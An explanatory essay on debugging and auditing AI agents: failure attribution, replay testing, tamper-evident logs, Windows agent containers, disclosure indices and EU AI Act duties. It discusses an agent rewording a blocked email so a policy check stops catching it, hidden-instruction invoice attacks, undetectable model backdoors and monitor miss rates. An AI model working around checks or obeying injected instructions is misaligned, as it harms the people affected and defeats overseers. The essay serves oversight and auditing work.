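An error can also occur long before anyone notices a problem. Suppose that at step 4 the agent misreads the travel policy and writes a note that the nightly cap applies to each claim. Nothing looks wrong until step 31, when it files two claims, and everything it has done since step 4 is consistent with that note. The person supervising it may see only the final claims, and Jenkins and colleagues warn that another company may control the logs of the earlier steps.

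Such errors are more likely in long runs. If a run has 50 steps and each independently succeeds 98% of the time, all 50 succeed in about 36% of runs (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99% per step, that rises to about 61%. For 95% of runs to succeed, each step has to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

The calculation assumes that one bad step ruins a run and that steps don't affect each other. Real agents sometimes catch their own mistakes, which makes them more reliable than the calculation predicts, but they also build on mistakes they miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a 2026 benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same software one after another. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the software to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when the agents had to continue from their own earlier work.

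Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model can trace a failure to its source. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles share a task. Three experts marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. They blamed the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labeling took them 84 hours, or almost half an hour per log, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

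The researchers had GPT-4o look for the same agents and steps in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once worked best for finding the agent, and going step by step worked best for finding the step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

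Part of the difficulty was that the Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with complete traces, including each agent's inputs and the design of the system. Without the inputs and the design, the share of faulty steps that the best trace-reading method identified fell from 30% to 17%. Letting the debugging program also rerun the system from suspicious points added only three percentage points.

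Better models have helped too. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Who&When logs to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*.

| Study | Failures examined | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 logs, outputs only (best method for each column) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
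| Chen and colleagues | 220 complete traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same traces, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Short logs, about 9 steps | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Long logs, about 29 steps | 57–82% | 25–39% |

The percentages in the last two rows imply only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so one long log changes the result by more than three percentage points. Still, even recent models miss the responsible step in most of the longer logs, and failures can be much longer. The 1,140 failures that people reviewed for *LongRCA Bench* (2026) average 156 steps.

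The scores also depend on what researchers count as the cause. Chen and colleagues blame whichever component was supposed to catch a mistake but didn't. If the expense agent misreads the cap at step 4 and a checking agent approves the claims at step 32, Zhang and colleagues would call step 4 the cause and Chen and colleagues would call it step 32, though a developer could reasonably repair either.

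Some researchers sort failures by type instead. In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues derived 14 types of failure from 150 traces of multi-agent systems, in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. Such a list gives developers something to look for. Two design changes the researchers tried improved results by 9.4% and 15.6%. But they found that inadequate checking was also common in successful runs.

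Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. Asking the agent is no better, since the reasons it gives may not reflect what led to its actions. To find out whether the misread cap caused the split bill, the developer would have to restore the run just after the misreading, correct only that note, and let the agent continue. She would then compare the result with runs from the same point with the note unchanged. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) automates a similar test. It replaces one step of a run with a random alternative that the model might have produced, and measures how much the distribution of outcomes changes. So far Shah has validated it only on synthetic examples.

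### Changing the cause

If the test confirms that the misread cap caused the problem, the developer has to retrain the model or change something around it, such as its instructions, because she can't correct the misreading directly in the model.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, explains why such changes go wrong. A trained model mixes its inputs, so if engineers alter one and retrain, the weights on all the others may change too. The paper calls this the CACE principle, for "changing anything changes everything". It also warns against training a second model to correct the first one's outputs. The second model learns to compensate for the first one's particular errors, so a later improvement to the first can make the combination worse.

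Sculley and colleagues drew on engineering experience with older kinds of models and reported no experiments. The principle applies at least as well to an agent's instructions, because the model processes them all together. If the developer adds "never split a hotel bill", the agent may also stop separating the bills of two colleagues who shared a booking, which it used to do correctly.

Changes that look trivial can have large effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues took a false statement from a model's own earlier reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user or a tool. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the statement rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. A developer who changed how the harness labels its messages could therefore unintentionally change how often the agent catches its mistakes.

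She can avoid some of this by having the harness reject a second claim for the same hotel and night. But the agent would still misunderstand the cap and might start splitting restaurant bills.

### Confirming the fix

After the change, the developer runs the agent ten times and sees no split bills. If the change did nothing at all, she would still get this result 60% of the time, because 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. To show with 95% confidence that the fault now occurs in fewer than 1% of runs, she needs

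0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That is 299 runs without a failure. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean runs is about 3/*n*. If a split bill turns up, she needs more runs, and if split bills turn up often, she has to go back to looking for the cause.

Three hundred runs need not be expensive. The 50 airline tasks that Chaduvula and colleagues studied cost $11.36 to run, so 300 similar tasks would cost about $68. But those runs check for only one fault. Under Sculley and colleagues' principle, she should also check everything the agent used to do correctly. If the provider then replaces the model with a new version, her results will be from the old one.

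Comparing whole runs is also an imprecise way to test a small change. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that two runs may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. The system it describes instead edits what the model receives at one decision point and replays the run from there. This makes the edit's effect easier to see, but a developer who tests only the step where the agent reads the travel policy won't find out whether she has broken the step where it files the claim.

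### Can testing and AI debuggers replace understanding?

Doctors prescribe some medicines because trials show they work, without knowing exactly how. A developer could debug an agent the same way, by measuring how often it fails and trying changes suggested by another model until the failure rate is low enough.

This is reasonable for common faults and feasible for rarer ones. By the rule of three, showing that a fault occurs less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 clean runs. At the price of the airline tasks, that would cost roughly $6,800, which a company that handles millions of claims might gladly pay. The bigger problem is that the result holds only for claims like the ones in the test. If the agent fails on a type of invoice that the developer never included, more runs won't reveal the fault, and an attacker will look for such an invoice.

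AI debuggers have improved so quickly that their current scores are a poor guide to what they will be able to do in a year. They are also more useful than you would expect from their scores on single logs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, all three methods were often wrong about individual failures, but each correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the cause of the most failures overall, which is enough for a team to know where to start work.

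Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, judged AI debuggers by whether their repairs worked, which avoids disputes over labels. They collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, in which agents handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop. They gave a debugging model the whole run, told it that the run had failed, and had it propose one replacement action at one step. They then restored the shop to its state before that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue five times. Because a second attempt may succeed by luck, they also replayed the agent's own action five times from the same point and subtracted that success rate from the repair's. When they restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, 28% of the attempts succeeded.

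The highest-scoring of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, but the differences between the models were too small to rank them. There were five failures that no model repaired. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Nine models rewrote the email, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded at least four times out of five. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund in the step before the email, and the agent failed all five times. It had succeeded three times out of five when the researchers left that step unchanged.

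These results are impressive for a program working without help, but rewriting one email doesn't stop the agent from leaving out the same information next week. The agents that failed were also small models in a simulated shop that researchers could restore exactly, whereas a real company can't take back an email to try another one.

A model that explains failures well does not necessarily prevent them. Canale and Soulis had some of the models supervise the same runs as they unfolded, with one chance to intervene and no knowledge of how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 31 points as a live supervisor, compared with 45 when it diagnosed the failures afterwards. The other three models that did both jobs showed no clear difference.

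Understanding complements testing, because knowing even a little about a fault can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose that one hotel bill in twenty includes parking, and that the agent splits all of those and no others. The fault looks random to a developer who hasn't noticed this, and she needs 59 runs to be reasonably sure of seeing it and 299 clean runs to show that she has brought it below 1%. If she discovers the connection with parking, she can reproduce the fault with a single bill, even if she has no idea how the model's weights produce it. After the repair, 14 clean runs on bills with parking are enough to show with 95% confidence that the agent splits fewer than a fifth of them, since 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04. That is fewer than 1% of all hotel bills, provided that the repair hasn't made the agent split any others.

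## What must a system record so that it can be audited?

An auditor usually has to judge a single run of an agent that happened weeks or months ago, using records that belong to the company she is auditing. Unlike a developer debugging the agent, who can run it many more times, she can't repeat the run to fill in a missing entry, because the customer database has changed since then and the provider may have replaced the model.

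*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an agent system's records must contain for it to be audited. In the paper's example, a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company has to find out what happened, whether the agent broke a rule, and who or what was responsible. The paper calls a system accountable if an auditor can determine whether it followed the rules and who is responsible if it didn't. The main claim, that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable, is close to true by definition, since an auditor can't determine either without evidence. The paper's list of what the evidence must include is more useful.

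### The five parts of a verdict

An audit ends in a verdict, which Nian and colleagues write as

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

Here *s* is the action under audit, *c* is its context, *ν* is the finding that it complied with or violated a stated rule, *r* is the component or chain of components responsible, and *σ* is whatever guarantees that nobody has altered the record. In the email case, the auditor might conclude that the agent sent this message to this address (*s*), on its second attempt (*c*), in violation of the rule on account numbers (*ν*), at an employee's request and through another company's mail software (*r*), according to a signed log (*σ*).

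She can fill in each part only if the system meets a corresponding condition, and the paper proposes two measures for each.

| Part of the verdict | Condition | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; share of the necessary details that survive for each |
| Context | Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases that appear in the record; total length of the missing phases |
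| Compliance | Policy checkability | Share of rules that the record is sufficient to decide; time between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
| Responsibility | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of chain recovered |
| Integrity | Evidence integrity | Strength of the protection against changes; time needed to verify the record |

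The paper argues that all five conditions are needed because any one can fail while the other four hold. It does not formally prove that five are enough. It lets each company set the scores its system must reach, since a hospital needs higher scores than a restaurant, but gives no guidance on how to choose them. A company could therefore require only the scores its existing logs achieve.

### A log that looks complete

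A log can record every action and still be nearly useless. Suppose an auditor needs five details to reconstruct a database query: the time, the database, the caller, the query and the data returned. A log that gives only the time and the database scores 100% for covering the action but 40% for detail. The auditor can tell that the agent looked something up, but not whose records it requested.

Gaps between the entries are harder to notice. Suppose the agent queries the customer records at 10:00 and tries to send an email, but an automatic policy check blocks it. The agent changes the text and tries again, an employee approves the new version, and the agent sends it at 10:09. If the log shows only the query and the sent email, the run looks routine, even though both entries are complete, down to the full text of the message.

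With these events in the log, the auditor would compare the two drafts to see whether the agent removed the sensitive information or only reworded it so that the check no longer detected it. She would also ask whether the employee knew about the block, because someone who sees only the second draft has less reason to read it closely. If the run had six phases (the query, the first attempt, the block, the revision, the approval and the sending), this log covers two.

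A missing entry is also ambiguous. If the log contains no approval, either nobody approved the email or the software didn't record it. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems could mark the start and end of each phase, so that an auditor can tell an empty phase from an unrecorded one, but they consider the problem unsolved.

### One missing field

Nian and colleagues call rules that are precise enough for a program to check against a log "structural policies". A check has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log is insufficient to decide (written ⊥).

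Take the rule that the agent may send an email only after a person has approved it. For every email *e* in the log, there must be an approval *a* such that

decision(*a*) = yes, draft(*a*) = draft(*e*) and time(*a*) < time(*e*)

To check this, an auditor needs to know what the employee decided, when she decided it, when the email went out, and which draft each entry refers to. Suppose the log shows an approval at 10:05 and an email at 10:09, but doesn't record the draft. The employee may have approved the message that went out, or an earlier draft that the agent then changed. The log is consistent with both, so the result is ⊥. If the software had stored a short fingerprint of the text with each entry, the auditor could compare the two fingerprints to see whether the approved draft was the one sent.

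The paper's proposition generalizes this. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule requires, and *S* the set of steps in the run whose entries could supply them. If some field in *F* is missing from the entries for every step in *S*, the result is ⊥, because the rule is decidable only if those entries together contain every field in *F*.

Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, but it has large practical consequences. Adding ten million entries in the same format would not close the gap, which affects every email the agent has sent and every other rule that depends on knowing which version a person approved. If 8 of a company's 20 rules need the missing field, auditors can decide at most 12 from the log.

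The proposition is slightly too strict to describe real audits. If the log reliably records approvals and shows none before 10:09, the auditor can find a violation without knowing anything about drafts. An auditor can therefore prove some violations from a log without the field, but can't clear an agent that may have written more than one draft.

A company should write its rules before it designs its log, because a field added later won't appear in the old entries.

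Some rules don't fit the scheme because they depend on meaning, such as "The agent must not disclose information that could identify the customer." Nian and colleagues leave such rules for future research, even though the complaint about the email in their own example may well involve one. A program can check whether a message contains an account number, but a message about "the baker on Mill Street who missed two payments" may identify someone just as surely, and no field in the log would show that.

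### Protecting the record

Everything so far assumes that nobody has edited the log. An administrator might want to delete the record of the blocked attempt to protect the company or himself. The paper ranks protection against such tampering on four levels, from 0 to 3.

At level 0, the log is an ordinary file or database table. Anyone with permission to write to it can delete an entry without leaving a trace.

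At level 1 the log is append-only, so the storage software allows new entries but prevents anyone from removing or reordering old ones. The auditor has to trust that software and whoever runs it. Nothing in the entries themselves would reveal tampering, so if the administrator gives her an edited copy of the log, she can't tell by looking at it.

Level 2 adds a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that produce the same string. The software computes a hash for every entry *e* from its text and the hash before it:

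*h*₁ = *H*(*e*₁), *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *e*₂), *h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂, *e*₃), and so on

Suppose *e*₂ is the blocked attempt and the administrator changes it to "draft saved". The new text no longer produces the stored *h*₂. He can replace *h*₂ as well, but the software computed *h*₃ from the old *h*₂, so *h*₃ is wrong. To hide the change, he has to recompute every hash up to the end of the log. A computer can do this in seconds, and the chain is then consistent again. His change can be detected only if someone he can't influence kept a copy of a later hash, just as the tax office's commitment was convincing because an old newspaper contained it.

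At level 3 the software also signs the entries with a private key. Anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce them. The administrator can no longer rebuild the chain if the private key is on a machine he doesn't control. The agent shouldn't have access to the key either. The administrator could still delete entries from the end of the log, because the remaining entries would have valid hashes and signatures. To detect this, the auditor needs an outside record of the log's length.

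Verifying a long chain of hashes can be slow. In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach described a tamper-evident log that arranges the hashes as a tree, in which each hash is computed from the two below it. An auditor can use about 20 hashes to confirm that one entry belongs to a log of a million, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

All these methods protect an entry only after the software has written it. If the harness records an approval that never took place, the signature will prove only that the harness recorded it. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log protects it only from the moment of signing, and someone may have altered it before then.

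### Who was responsible?

A single agent's log may show which program acted but not who gave it the task. Suppose a company's agent gives a task to a second agent, which selects a "skill" (a ready-made set of instructions and code) that an outside developer wrote. The skill calls an online service, which returns sensitive data. If the log records only that the second agent made the call, the company will probably blame that agent, even though the first agent assigned the task and the fault may be in the skill.

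Nian and colleagues measure attribution by counting the recorded links from the component that acted back to the first gap. A log that names the second agent and the employee who started the task, but nothing in between, scores only one link. When several agents influence one another's work, responsibility forms a network rather than a chain and is even harder to reconstruct.

Following a chain across several companies requires identifiers that they all recognise. In 2025, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed shared systems for this in "Infrastructure for AI Agents". Each agent would have an identifier that others could use to look up information about it, such as any certification it has passed. A separate mechanism would link the agent to a person or company accountable for it. They compare such systems to protocols the internet already depends on, such as the one that lets a browser confirm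 it has reached a bank's real website.

Tobin South and colleagues proposed a related tool in the same year, a signed token with which a person authorises a particular agent to do particular things for her. A mail service could check the token before accepting the email. Nian and colleagues object that the token covers only the moment of authorisation. It would show that the agent was allowed to send email for the employee, but not that she asked for this email.

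### Separate accounts in Windows

Operating systems have long recorded which user account did what. But IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains that a program normally runs with the permissions of the account that starts it. So if an employee starts an agent in the ordinary way and it deletes a file, the system's records may attribute the deletion to her.

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced separate accounts for agents. In the first version, an assistant called Copilot Actions could click and type in a user's applications, but did so under its own account. The separate accounts follow a principle that Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) calls non-repudiation, under which people should be able to observe everything an agent does and distinguish it from what the user does. If a file is deleted, for example, the company can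 tell whether the employee or the agent deleted it, so neither is blamed for what the other did.

Microsoft has delivered part of this. In June 2026, its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers, which let developers set limits that Windows enforces on an agent. A "process container" restricts a program within the user's environment, and a "session container" gives the agent a separate account and desktop. The containers were still in early preview in July, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026), and Microsoft made them generally available on 7 October.

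Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reported that Microsoft had yet to release some identity controls. These would use Entra, its service for managing accounts across an organisation, to separate an agent's activity from an employee's. Later in October, Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026) described an extension of Entra that gives agents on people's own computers their own identities, including agents that security software discovers automatically.

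| Windows feature | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Separate account in the experimental "agent workspace" | In preview, and off by default, when Microsoft last described it in December 2025 |
| Session containers, with a separate account | Generally available |
| Process containers, within the user's environment | Generally available |
| Reports on access that the rules forbid | Available for process containers only |
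| Entra controls that separate agent and employee activity | Not in the 7 October release |
| Tamper-evident log of agents' actions | A stated principle in 2025 |

The reports would be less useful to an auditor than they sound. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes three modes. "Enforcement" blocks forbidden operations, "Learning" blocks them and records the attempts, and "Permissive" allows them and records them. Developers are supposed to use the two recording modes to work out which permissions an agent needs. A company that then switches to "Enforcement" would apparently get no report of a blocked attempt, the same event that was missing from the email log. The containers that produce reports also lack separate accounts.

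Microsoft wrote in 2025 that Windows "should" be able to verify agents' actions with a tamper-evident log. The June announcement promised "full auditability" for session containers but did not describe such a log.

Coding agents are a further exception, because they usually work in the user's own session. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* explains that the system can tag the processes such an agent starts, but this provides weaker separation than a separate account. A separate Windows account also doesn't change records outside Windows. If the agent signs in to a website with the employee's password, the website will log her as the user.

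### How far do current systems fall short?

Nian and colleagues argue that no single stage is enough to make a system auditable. Before deployment, engineers can inspect the code for missing log entries, but they can't see what the agent will do. While the agent runs, software can check and record each action. Afterwards, an auditor can use only what remains. Their evidence for each stage all comes from tools that members of the group built, as they acknowledge.

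To study the stage before deployment, the researchers used a program called Agent Audit to scan the code of six well-known open-source agent projects. It reported 617 security problems and classed 269 as critical. In 64% of cases, the problem was a tool that accepts unchecked input from the model. The researchers reason that projects that neglect basic security are unlikely to keep trustworthy records.

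That may be right, but the scan did not measure record-keeping, which can be excellent in a tool that doesn't check its inputs and absent from a secure one. Some of the 617 findings may also be false alarms, since only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the researchers scanned OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, the scanner reported 680 findings, and an automatic review dismissed 615 as probably false. Their comparison of earlier research is more relevant to record-keeping. Only two of the approaches they examined protected their records with cryptography or made tampering evident.

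Aegis checks and records a running agent's tool calls. It sits between the model's request and the tool that would carry it out. It extracts the text from the request, looks for signs of an attack and applies the company's rules. Then it allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained entry with the name of the tool called, the full request, the result, the time and the decision. In a test of 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and less than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. At the median delay, a run with 50 calls would take less than half a second longer in total, while a model typically needs between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

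This is the paper's most convincing result because it removes the objection that thorough records would slow agents down. The result doesn't include the cost of storing the records or having someone read them.

The figures on attacks are less informative. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but the researchers had selected them, and a real attacker would look for different ones. Even among attacks like these, up to about 6% could still get through, by the rule of three. Aegis also raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a run of 50 harmless calls has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.988⁵⁰ ≈ 0.45), and employees who keep seeing false alarms may start approving everything.

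Systems that block actions also need records. In the email case, the check stopped the first draft but let through a second, which caused the harm. Aegis would have recorded both attempts and the approval, but not the full chain of responsibility. Of that chain, it captures the component that made the call, some information about the session, and only part of what came before.

The last experiment tested whether an auditor can tell which agent wrote a text when the logs are missing. Logs are easily lost when several companies are involved. For example, someone may paste an agent's answer into a customer-service ticket, which keeps the text but not the record of who produced it. The method, implicit execution tracing, uses a secret key to slightly change how often each agent uses certain words. An auditor who has the keys can later estimate from the finished text which agent wrote each passage.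 In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of the tokens correctly.

The method did much worse when the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers. Its accuracy in attributing text to agents fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, while the methods they compared it with scored between 0 and 4.2%. Guessing at random among four to six agents would give the right answer 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods' very low scores suggest that the test was harder than choosing among four to six agents, but an auditor could not rely on a method that is wrong about three times out of four.

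A company also has to build these signals into its agents in advance, and the method doesn't show whether anyone approved the email. The researchers have not tested it against an attacker who tries to remove the signals, and they have not audited any deployed system all the way from the raw records to a verdict.

### Common formats and provenance graphs

Companies often already collect traces to find out why their software is slow or failing. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for such data, has been drafting conventions for agents. Its traces consist of "spans", each covering one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. A span has a start time, an end time, an identifier and the identifier of the span it belongs to. Software can use the identifiers to draw the run as a tree, with the agent's task at the top and operations such as a database query or an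 email below it. The conventions also standardize the names of details such as the model, the tool and the agent, which should make it easier to combine records from different suppliers.

Engineers designed such traces for a different purpose, and two of their usual settings can leave out records that an auditor needs. In the versions of the conventions that OpenTelemetry published in 2025, the content of prompts and the details of tool calls were optional because they may be sensitive. A company that keeps the default gets an entry for every database query without the query itself. Engineers also commonly save only a sample of traces to reduce costs. A sample is enough to measure speed, but if the company keeps one trace in ten, the trace of the email that leaked is probably gone.

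Nian and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that a trace records what each step did but not what information it relied on. In the email case, the trace would show that the agent read 40 customer records and then wrote a message, but the auditor couldn't tell from it which record the leaked detail came from.

A provenance graph is meant to answer this kind of question. Its nodes are pieces of data, the operations that used or produced them, and the people or programs responsible. An arrow from one node to another means that the first depended on the second. To investigate the leak, an auditor would follow the arrows back from the email through the draft and the model call to the records. Samuel King and Peter Chen used the same idea in 2003 to investigate break-ins, with a system that traced a suspicious file back through the programs and files that could have affected it. In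 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a standard vocabulary for provenance graphs.

Such investigations often run into what security researchers call dependency explosion. If a program reads a thousand files and then writes one, the graph has to show the new file as dependent on all thousand, because nobody recorded what happened inside the program. A language model is an extreme case because it receives the whole text of the run at each step, so the graph shows each sentence it writes as dependent on all 40 records and everything else in that text. The auditor can search the records for an account number that appears in the email, but if the email contains a paraphrase or a conclusion from several records, she can't tell from the graph which of them mattered.

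### Why the agent did it

Suppose the company does everything right. The log contains both drafts in full, the block, the approval with a fingerprint of the approved text, and a complete chain from the employee to the mail service. The entries have valid signatures, and an outside party holds the latest hash. The auditor reads that the check blocked the first draft, which included a customer's account number. The second draft replaced the number with a description of the baker on Mill Street, and it passed.

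As with the split hotel bill, she still can't tell why. The model may have misjudged how easily a neighbour would recognise the baker, or it may have learned in training that rewording a blocked message usually gets it through.

Nian and colleagues deliberately leave the model's internal states out of the record. They also reject interpretability as a sixth condition, arguing that sufficiently detailed records largely provide it. This is reasonable if the aim is to assign responsibility, because the company has to answer for the email it sent whatever happened inside the model. But the company also has to decide what to change. If the model misjudged what identifies a person, better instructions might be enough. If it has learned to work around checks, it may do the same with payments or passwords, and a stricter email filter would just be another check for it to work around.

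A developer could replay the run from the blocked attempt to measure how often the agent rephrases private information instead of removing it, but the company wouldn't learn from this what the agent does with payments. The log may also contain the reasoning the model wrote before its second draft, but nobody can confirm from the log that this reasoning is faithful.

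## What can people outside the company find out?

The auditor who examined the leaked email could use the company's records. A customer considering the same agent and the baker on Mill Street can see only what the developer chooses to publish, unless a court or regulator intervenes.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records how much developers publish about 30 prominent general-purpose agents, chosen from 95 candidates and publicly available by the end of 2025. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five operate a browser or device, and 13 automate business processes. For each agent, the researchers searched documentation, websites and published papers for 45 pieces of information, such as its price and its emergency stop. They did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of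 the 30.

No information was found for 227 of the 1,350 entries, which cover 45 questions about each of 30 agents. Eight of the questions concern safety and evaluation, and 135 of their 240 entries (56%) were empty, compared with 8% of all the others. For 25 agents, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Business agents had the most gaps (66% of their safety entries) and chat agents the fewest (44%). Claude Code was the only agent with information for all eight safety questions.

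When an entry is empty, the developer may still have tested the agent thoroughly and shown the results to customers under a confidentiality agreement. A customer may also learn very little from a filled entry. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, reports that a security firm tried to break into the system behind its Breeze agents, but publishes neither the method nor the results.

Many developers publish a "system card", a report on how they tested a model. But Staufer and colleagues found only four agents with a card that covers the agent itself. A card for the model alone leaves out the harness, tools and permissions. The first edition of the index, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found a similar imbalance, with ample information about what agents can do but limited information about how developers manage the risks. The researchers have since changed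 which agents they include, so the two editions don't show whether disclosure is getting better or worse.

Some of the index's findings concern people who never chose to use an agent. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no sign that the agent tells people by default that it is an AI. Six agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically so a website can confirm where they came from. A website's owner may therefore have a complete log of a damaging visit and still not know that the visitor was an agent, or whose agent it was.

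The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers the companies that make the underlying models. Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues published its third edition in December 2025, scoring 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, though part of the fall may be due to changes to the questions and the addition of new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and the effects of their models after release. These gaps also affect agents, because nearly all of the 30 in the agent index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

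### Three kinds of access

Readers also have to trust that what the company publishes is accurate. To check it, an auditor needs access to the system, and what she can establish depends on the kind of access. "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company developed and deployed the system, such as training data, code and internal test results.

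Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the expense agent ever changes a supplier's bank details because of an instruction hidden in an invoice. With black-box access, she can submit thousands of doctored invoices. A single success proves the attack works, but if every attempt fails, she has learned only about invoices like the ones she tried.

That is little help if the fault has a rare trigger. Suppose the agent misbehaves only when an invoice contains three particular words in a particular order, and its vocabulary has 50,000 words. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible triggers, and at a thousand tries a second she would need almost 4,000 years to test them all. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can hide a trigger in a model so that nobody who can only query it and the original can feasibly find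 even one input on which they differ.

Queries also don't show which part of the system produced a result. If the agent refuses a doctored invoice, the model may have rejected the instruction or a separate filter may have caught it. That filter might be missing from another customer's version. The auditor also can't confirm that she is testing the same model customers use unless the company has published a commitment to the weights, as the tax office did with its rule.

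With white-box access, she can calculate which changes to an invoice would make the forbidden request more likely, instead of guessing, and use them to work towards a successful attack. She can also retrain a copy of the model slightly to see whether it lacks a dangerous ability or has only learned not to display it. However, Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed triggers, for some simpler kinds of model, that even someone who can see all the weights cannot detect.

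The development records might show that the company's own testers found the fault in March and that a manager released the agent anyway, which an auditor could not learn by querying the agent or examining its weights. But the company wrote these records and may not have tested for the fault at all, so the auditor still needs to check them against the system.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues conclude that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access. Auditors with more access could leak the weights or trade secrets, so the researchers suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises or through an interface that never releases the weights, under legal duties of confidentiality. They draw on research into attacks and model internals to argue for more access. They did not compare real audits with different levels of access, so they can't say how many more faults an auditor would find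 with more access.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will require some disclosure. Articles 12, 13 and 14 apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. In the table, the "provider" is the company that puts the system on the market, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it.

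| Article | Requirement | Who must comply | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime | Provider | Provider, deployer and, on request, regulators |
| 13 | Instructions explain the system's abilities, limits and outputs well enough to use it properly | Provider | Deployer |
| 14 | People can oversee the system, disregard its output and stop it | Provider, through the design | The people a deployer assigns to oversee it |
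| 86 | A person whom a decision significantly affects can get an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployer | The affected person |

The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and the duties for regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed articles, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and it is unclear how much anyone can use it before the rules that define those systems apply.

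These articles give the public less than the table may suggest. The records under Article 12 go to companies and regulators, and only Article 86 gives anything to the person affected. Article 12 sets out the purpose of the records but mostly leaves the details to the provider. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A company might therefore comply with a log that omits which draft an employee approved, the one missing field that made the email audit impossible. The Act generally requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, so a person who complains after seven months may find that the logs are gone.

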